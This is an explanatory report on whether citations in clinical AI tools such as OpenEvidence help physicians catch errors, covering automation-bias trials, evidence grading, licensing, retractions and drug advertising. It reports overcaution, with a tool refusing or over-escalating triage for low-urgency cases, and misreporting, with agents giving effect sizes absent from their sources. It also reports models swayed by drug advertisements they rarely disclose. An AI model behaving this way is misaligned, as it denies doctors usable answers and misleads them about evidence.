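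A health library tracked which links readers opened in literature searches that its librarians had prepared on request. *When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches* reports that readers opened 10% of 10,381 links to scholarly papers, but 38% of the links to the reference work UpToDate. The low rate for papers doesn't mean that readers ignored the searches, since someone given 40 papers may need only four. The gap suggests that people prefer a source they can use quickly.

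Doctors open more links when the task requires it. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians used software that summarised a complex patient's record and linked each summary to the original notes. They opened an average of 2.9 links per review, ranging from 0.9 for one patient to 5.8 for another. The study required them to write a summary of each case, so they had more reason to open the links than a doctor between appointments.

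None of these studies shows whether opening a source changed a decision. A tool's developer could partly answer this by logging which citations doctors open, how long they stay on the page and whether they then rephrase the question.

### What checking costs

In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the American physician Ashoo (2026) divides verification into three steps, similar to Peng and Feng's three questions. The first, confirming that the source exists and contains the claim, may take seconds. The last, deciding whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient, can mean redoing the work the tool was supposed to save.

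Clinicians have little time to check sources. *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform* cites a review that estimated they have 0.4 to 0.8 questions per patient and leave about two-thirds unanswered. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have 8 to 16 questions. If she asked a tool all of them and spent two minutes checking one source for each, she would need 16 to 32 minutes. In the study by Lotan and colleagues, OpenEvidence returned an average of 33 citations per prompt. Spending 30 seconds on each would take over a quarter of an hour for a single question.

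Trials have measured the total time doctors spend with AI, but not the time they spend checking it. *Better Together* (2025), from the Boston hospital BIDMC, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with a chatbot took nearly two minutes longer per case than those with conventional resources. The physicians with the chatbot made better decisions about managing patients, and 3.7% of their responses could have caused mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% in the other group. The potential for severe harm was nearly identical in both groups. One of the researchers suggested that some of the benefit may have come from slowing down.

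The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI. The task was not medical, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that users defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check.

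### What happens when the advice is wrong

The usual reference point is an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw some cases without AI predictions, some with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

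The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. That last difference could have been due to chance, even though the biased model's heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites the experiment as a warning about overreliance.

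Experience helps radiologists catch wrong AI suggestions, but even the most experienced miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

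Doctors may find a language model's written advice easier to challenge than heat maps or ratings. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had just completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to criticise its output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the advice for three cases.

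About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who got flawed advice scored 14 points lower for diagnostic reasoning after adjustment, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If performance on those was unaffected, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

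Doctors in the trial missed many errors even though they had been trained and had access to other references. Ashoo concludes from this that the training made no difference, but the trial can't show that because every participant had the training. Untrained physicians might have done worse.

Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that measured something close to the share of errors caught. Junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o and detected 15.8% of its hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. If doctors generally caught so few, a tool with sources would have to be nearly as accurate as an opaque one to result in fewer missed errors in the earlier comparison. Senior doctors working in their own field might catch many more.

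None of these experiments involved clinicians treating their own patients, and clinicians may behave differently in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA with real patients. To check whether doctors had copied PreA's assessments into their notes, the researchers used a program trained to distinguish notes written with PreA's help from notes written without it. The program did barely better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how those doctors would have reacted to a wrong suggestion. They could also have accepted an occasional bad one without changing the notes as a whole.

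### Does visible reasoning make doctors defer?

Lack and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning can lead clinicians to defer to it, and that people should stop asking models to give reasons for their answers. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make software look as if it thinks. That alone doesn't make people defer to it, since they often ignore each other's reasoning. But if a doctor also believes that the system knows more than she does, she may let its conclusion replace her own weighing of the evidence.

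A doctor seldom gets clear feedback on an AI's errors, because a patient on the wrong dose of apixaban may come to no harm for months, or may bleed for some other reason. By contrast, someone whose washing machine keeps underestimating when it will finish soon learns to ignore the estimate.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but other researchers have found effects in this direction. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave explanations to 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly worse, and correct ones did not significantly improve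 them.

Experienced doctors seem harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers. Explanations raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool was wrong, and medical students fell in between. Orson Xu, who led the work, thinks experts test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. If so, a surgeon with a question about kidney drugs may respond more like a medical student.

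The best evidence against the deference argument comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Share whose diagnosis matched GPT-4's when it was wrong |
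|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, and they followed wrong advice far less often than those who saw five options. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists spot errors.

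The table supports only part of that conclusion. Radiologists who saw hardly any explanation followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the full reasoning. The reasoning helped more by getting radiologists to accept correct advice. Some of its advantage also came from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed one more case correctly when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but not in a stricter comparison limited to cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists. So visible reasoning did not cause the blind deference that Lack and colleagues fear, but it also did not clearly help radiologists catch errors.

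### When the citation supports the wrong answer

Reasoning and citations may affect doctors differently, and few experiments have looked at citations. In *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI*, Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues (2026) tested a tool built to give traceable evidence. They randomly assigned physicians to answer 16 open questions about four cases, using either the tool or their usual searches. Specialists who didn't know which method each physician had used scored the answers. The median score was 2.83 with Arkangel and 2.46 without it, and the two groups took about the same time.

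But 202 physicians started the trial, and the analysis includes only the 71 who finished. If doctors who struggled with one method were more likely to quit, the groups were no longer comparable, despite the random assignment. After adjustment for the physicians' backgrounds, the difference could have been due to chance. The trial also compared the whole tool with ordinary searching, so even a statistically clear difference would not show that anyone read the sources or that the sources caused the improvement.

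*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) is more relevant to the effect of citations. In that study, 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 64% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 65% of the time if theirs was right.

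A supporting citation made doctors much more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Doctors who were wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time when it included a citation and 34% of the time when it did not. Doctors who were right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it included a citation and 92% of the time when it did not.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. If that share is p, a supporting citation brings a gain of 43 percentage points in p of the disagreements and a loss of 57 points in the rest. It does more good than harm if

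0.43 × p > 0.57 × (1 − p), which means p > 57%

A good model will usually meet that standard on questions a doctor finds hard, but it is less likely to when the doctor is a specialist asking about her own patient.

The figures have more than one possible explanation. The study seems to have compared questions where the citation supported the answer with questions where it didn't, rather than adding citations at random, so the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways. The 92% could mean that doctors noticed when a source didn't support the advice, as supporters of traceability hope. The 35% doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, because a source that is out of date or describes different patients can support a wrong answer, and a doctor who opens it will find no discrepancy.

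### Screens that make checking easier

There is little direct evidence on which screen design best helps doctors catch errors, so developers have to reason from studies like these.

Showing the relevant passage beside each claim looks the most promising, because doctors don't have to open a link and search a long document. For the 76-year-old woman, the tool could show the dosing table's row for her kidney function, with the footnote about the trial's exclusions directly below. The passage has to include such caveats, because a doctor who has read it may see no need to open the full document.

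A tool can also mark sentences that its sources don't support. This helps doctors spend a few minutes of checking where it is most needed, but only if most of the warnings are right. The classifier that checked Google's AI Overviews would be wrong in about five of every six warnings if used on a tool that rarely makes unsupported claims. Doctors may also assume that an unmarked sentence has been approved, though this kind of marking doesn't show whether the source suits the patient. Developers should test for both problems before release.

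When authorities disagree, the tool can report the disagreement, as the prostate-screening tool did when the European and American guidelines differed. A doctor who reads "5 mg under the American label, 2.5 mg under the European one" has a specific reason to look further. Spitzer's results suggest some caution, since radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses were the most likely to accept a wrong first choice. Spitzer's team suspects that a long list seems complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. A stated conflict between two labels may work differently because neither answer is ranked first, but this would need testing.

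In the *Nature Medicine* study, physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, and most of all when an explanation came with it. A tool could therefore ask the doctor for her intended dose before showing its answer. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a view, and hardly helped afterwards. Asking first is also no use to a doctor who opened the tool because she didn't know what dose to give.

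### What would prove that sources reduce harm

Hardly any trials have made the comparison that matters, in which all the doctors get the same answers from the same model but only some can see the sources. Most trials compare AI with no AI, or one product with another. They also mostly use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out.

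A first trial could use simulated patients and AI answers with planted errors. Some answers would cite a source that contradicts them, some would cite a source that doesn't address the claim, and some would cite a sound source about a different group of patients. The researchers would record whether doctors opened each source, whether they caught the error, and how often they rejected correct advice. Another group of doctors could get irrelevant references. If they trusted the answers just as much, the references would mainly be reassuring them.

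Such a trial need not be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If doctors catch 20% of errors without sources and 40% with them, a study would need about 80 wrong answers per group to detect the difference. In practice it would need somewhat more, because answers from the same doctor are not independent. Researchers should also keep planted errors fairly rare, since doctors who see one in every other case may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

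Fewer missed errors in a simulation would still not prove that fewer patients come to harm. To show that, researchers would have to follow real care, where they can't plant errors. Suppose the model is wrong 3% of the time, doctors in the two groups catch the same 20% and 40% of those errors, and one missed error in 20 injures someone. Injuries would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 per 1,000 answers, and a study would need about 183,000 answers per group to detect the difference. OpenEvidence averaged around nine million queries a month over the period of the *JAMA* study, so researchers could easily find enough questions, but it would be harder to link each answer to a patient's record and work out whether an injury followed from the advice.

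## Obstacles in the medical literature and its supply

A tool can cite every source correctly and still give a doctor a poor basis for a decision. The doctor may be unable to open the source, or the study may be weak, out of date or in conflict with a guideline. The tool's owner also chooses which documents the tool searches and how it ranks them, and drug companies may be paying for the service.

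### Licences and paywalls

Much of the medical literature is behind paywalls. A tool can search PubMed abstracts for free, but abstracts usually leave out the dosing tables, exclusions and footnotes that doctors need. Developers therefore license full articles from publishers.

OpenEvidence has signed several such deals. When it announced its deal with the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), it promised answers drawn from the journal's latest invited reviews, with selected figures and tables. Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine* describes a broader agreement covering the full text of 13 journals. In March 2026 the company licensed more than 400 Wiley journals, including Cochrane's reviews, according to Buntz's *What Wiley’s OpenEvidence deal shows* (2026). Springer Nature followed in August. NEJM and the JAMA Network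 also license content to Abridge (2026), another clinical AI firm.

Licences can affect what a tool cites. If two trials disagree and the tool has the full text of one but only the abstract of the other, it has dozens of passages from the first that might match a doctor's question and only one from the second. When OpenEvidence had deals with only NEJM and JAMA, an expert quoted in AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI ‘that cannot hallucinate’* worried that relying on two journal groups would bias its answers. Later deals have made that less likely. Lotan and colleagues found that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent and came from high-impact journals, and that references in some specialties were more concentrated in a few journals than in others. Licensing may explain part of this pattern, but leading journals also publish many of the most important trials.

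A tool's licence to use an article doesn't necessarily give the doctor access to it. *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026) promises links to the original research, but a link doesn't guarantee free access. A doctor at a teaching hospital can probably open the article through the library, while one in a small practice may find only an abstract and a price. Librarians often help doctors get access, but one quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* couldn't get into the tool because she had no clinician's registration number. Developers could avoid much of the problem by negotiating the right to display the supporting passage beside the answer, as Elsevier can already do with its own books and journals.

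When a model has been trained on licensed articles, the doctor still needs a retrieved passage to inspect. In a product review also titled *OpenEvidence*, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), of the University of Toronto, report that the company's chief executive confirmed training on the full text of NEJM.

### How strong is the cited evidence?

A reference looks the same whether it leads to a large trial or six case reports. Evidence grades are meant to show the difference, and BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017) calls GRADE the most widely adopted system for producing them.

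GRADE reviewers rate all the evidence on one outcome together, such as every study of major bleeding on two doses of a drug. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

- flaws in how the researchers ran the studies (risk of bias)
- results that differ between studies
- patients, treatments or outcomes that don't quite match the question
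- too few patients or events for a precise estimate
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

Reviewers using the GRADE system rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when an effect is very large. A guideline panel separately decides whether its recommendation is strong or weak, and it sometimes makes a strong recommendation from low-certainty evidence.

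*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* collected quality ratings for 13,440 bodies of evidence in Cochrane reviews. Only 14% were rated high, 31% moderate, 34% low and 20% very low. The most common reasons for a lower rating were risk of bias and imprecision.

In July 2026 OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which assigns a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores each retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance, and a model evaluates the papers together.

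| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | Randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable studies with notable limitations, such as small samples or observational evidence on a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or better studies with several serious limitations |
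| D | Case reports, preclinical data or reasoning from how a drug works |
| U | No grade possible |

The company says EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE, but their ratings can differ. The evidence on apixaban for the 76-year-old woman is largely observational, so GRADE would usually start it at low, whereas the published description of EvidenceGrade suggests a B, for "moderate". If a panel made a strong recommendation based on weak evidence, that recommendation might even get an A. EvidenceGrade also rates only the papers the search found, so a contrary trial that the search missed can't lower the grade.

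The letter grades could cause confusion too. Mount Sinai's *Evidence Grades* describes the scale used by the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care. The Task Force gives screening for pancreatic cancer a D, which means it recommends against screening. A D from EvidenceGrade, however, means only that there is very little evidence.

OpenEvidence calls EvidenceGrade a starting point and a complement to expert reviews. Another vendor, iatroX, proposes a sensible test in *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* Reviewers trained in GRADE would work through the same questions as EvidenceGrade. Nobody appears to have published such a test yet. Any such test should report how often EvidenceGrade gives weak evidence an A or B, because overrating weak evidence is more dangerous than underrating strong evidence.

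### Two guidelines for one 22-year-old

Suppose a healthy 22-year-old asks her doctor whether she needs cervical screening. In 2018, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a Pap test, which looks for abnormal cells, every three years from age 21. Its 2024 draft update kept that advice for women in their twenties. The American Cancer Society's 2020 guideline recommends starting at 25, with a test for the virus HPV every five years.

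The two bodies largely agree about the facts. Cervical cancer is rare before 25, most abnormalities at that age clear up without treatment, and treating them can cause problems in later pregnancies. They disagree about whether the few cancers that early screening prevents are worth the extra procedures. A tool can't settle that disagreement by finding another paper. If it cites only one guideline, the doctor won't learn that there was a choice. If it blends the two guidelines, it might suggest starting at 23, which neither body recommends.

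A traceable answer could read:

> US guidelines disagree on cervical cancer screening for a 22-year-old at average risk. The Preventive Services Task Force (2018) recommends a Pap test every three years from age 21. The American Cancer Society (2020) recommends an HPV test every five years from age 25. The two groups weigh the harms of follow-up procedures differently. Neither recommendation covers patients with HIV or a weakened immune system.

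Each middle sentence would link to the relevant passage, and the tool would check for newer versions before showing the dates. An evidence grade wouldn't resolve the conflict, because both bodies made strong recommendations and EvidenceGrade could give either answer an A.

Guidelines also differ by country. England, for instance, starts screening at about 25. When Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence's in-depth report feature for screening guidelines for patients aged 18 to 30, 12 of the report's 13 references were American. They found that users outside the US have to state their location to get more relevant results. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries stated their location when they searched for ten common conditions. They judged about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but rated searches from the US higher for agreement with management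 guidelines. This is early evidence, because the clinicians were also the study's authors and completed only 80 evaluations.

### Combining many studies into one conclusion

Often there is no guideline to quote, and a tool has to combine the studies itself. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compared AI conclusions with those of Cochrane reviewers. They turned each review's aim into a question and split both the AI's answer and the reviewers' conclusion into atomic facts. Recall was the share of the reviewers' facts that the answer covered. Precision included a penalty for contradictions:

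precision = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share it contradicts)

If an answer has ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

Jung and colleagues also ran the agents in a "clean room" that blocked the Cochrane reviews, because agents given free access to the web tended to find the published conclusion instead of working it out. These are some of the results on 268 recent reviews:

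| System | Cochrane reviews | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Available | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Google AI Overviews | Available | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| o3-deep-research | Available | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| o3-deep-research | Blocked | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 by the same method. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.41 with the reviews blocked, so models are improving but remain far below the reviewers' score.

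OpenEvidence did best of the three consumer-facing tools the researchers audited, but 50.8% of its conclusions contradicted the Cochrane review at least once. A small share of contradictory facts could produce that figure. If each conclusion contained 20 facts and each fact had a 3.5% chance of contradicting the review, about half of the conclusions would contain a contradiction. Some of the contradictions are also debatable, since two doctors who labelled a sample of facts agreed on only 69% of them, and the AI judge agreed with them about as often. A tool can also score low on precision because it makes true statements that the review doesn't mention.

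More worryingly, agents reported treatment effects in the wrong direction and presented "very uncertain" evidence as firm. In the 20 agent logs that the researchers read closely, the agent made mistakes when combining the evidence in 18 and found or chose the wrong sources in six. Some agents gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

### Retracted papers and superseded guidelines

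Journals retract papers for fraud or serious error, but the text usually stays online and in training data. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three downloadable models on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons. They made only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 sound articles.

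The models had no web access, so this tested their parametric memory rather than clinical tools. A retrieval system can check each paper's identifier against a list of retractions, but it should do so both when it adds the paper to the corpus and when it answers. Ideally, it should also check the trials included in each review, because an unretracted review may include a retracted trial.

Superseded guidelines are harder to detect because no single list of them exists. Models also mix old advice with new, sometimes even when given the revised guideline. If both versions are in the corpus, the older one may match the question just as well. Editors should mark the older version as replaced and exclude it from ordinary searches, but keep it because an investigator may need it later.

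The date on an answer can mislead too. Martyniuk and McNeil point out that an OpenEvidence report shows the date it was generated, while an UpToDate article shows the date it was last updated. A report generated today may still rely on an old guideline. When they asked the same screening question a month later, the report had 23 references instead of 13. A doctor who wants to justify a decision later should save the answer she saw, since she may not be able to reproduce it.

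### When no study answers the question

Many patients, like the woman who needs apixaban, differ from everyone in the main trial. A tool would do better to say that the trial excluded patients like her, describe the observational studies, and show both labels than to refuse to answer or apply the trial to her without comment. If it claims that no trial exists, it should state what it searched and when, because it can't cite a document for that claim.

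A triage test suggests that refusing to answer has drawbacks. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, used 60 short cases to write 960 prompts asking how urgently a patient needed care. OpenEvidence declined to assign an urgency level for 65 of them (6.8%). All 65 described only symptoms, with no test results or other objective data, and the correct answer for each was home care or a routine appointment.

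In this test, the tool never withheld a recommendation in an emergency. Among clear-cut cases, it was right in 71.3% of the 449 responses that gave a recommendation, or about 67% of all 480 prompts if refusals count as failures. A doctor who gets no answer may also order an unnecessary visit to be safe.

OpenEvidence was also cautious when it did answer. It rated 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home as needing more urgent care, and underrated the urgency of 12.5% of emergencies. An earlier study with the same cases found that ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, underrated 51.6% of emergencies. Adding objective data cut the share of emergencies that OpenEvidence underrated from 25% to zero. A useful refusal would therefore name the missing information, such as blood pressure or oxygen level, so that the doctor can supply it and ask again.

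### Private rankings and drug advertising

Doctors can see which papers a commercial tool cites but not how it chose them. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes labels that mark references as highly relevant, new or from top journals. The labels don't show how much each factor counts or which papers the tool left out. According to Quinnipiac University's library guide, outsiders don't know exactly what is in the tool's training data or when the company updates it. Researchers can test the tool from outside, but *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 peer-reviewed evaluations up to January 2026, and the tool keeps changing.

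Advertising gives doctors another reason to want to know how a tool chooses what to tell them. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports that OpenEvidence and Doximity, a professional network for doctors, accept targeted drug advertisements, while UpToDate does not. In its August 2024 advertising policy, OpenEvidence says that advertisers can't influence answers because the advertising and information systems are "fully unconnected". There seems to be no independent audit of that separation.

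A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* shows why it matters to keep advertising separate from clinical information. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes how researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 general-purpose models 33 clinical cases, with or without a labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. They mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a set of written answers.

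The effect varied by model. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary of the study, the effect was more than 20 percentage points for Google's three models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, with no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models. The advertisements mostly changed which acceptable drug a model chose, and didn't clearly make any model recommend an unsuitable one.

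Citations offer little protection against this kind of influence. If both drugs are reasonable, a tool can cite a sound guideline for either, and a doctor who checks the guideline will find that it supports the advice. To detect the influence, she would need to know why the tool recommended one drug over the other, which is a question about faithfulness.

The researchers didn't test OpenEvidence, and they put the advertisement in the model's prompt. If OpenEvidence's systems are as separate as it says, its model never sees the advertisements and this effect can't occur. Doctors may still respond to an advertisement beside a neutral answer. EBSCO, which sells a competing product, stresses this danger in *Are physicians easy prey?*. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) warns that commercial deals can also lead a system to favour some sources over others. There is no good public evidence on whether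 advertisements or such deals have changed OpenEvidence's answers or what its users prescribe.

The company could test this by randomly hiding advertisements from some doctors and comparing the answers they receive and the prescriptions they write with those of other doctors. Hospitals now have more reason to ask for such a test. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that since December any US hospital can connect the tool to its patient records for free. The company's chief executive said in May that it was also developing a paid, ad-free version for large health systems.
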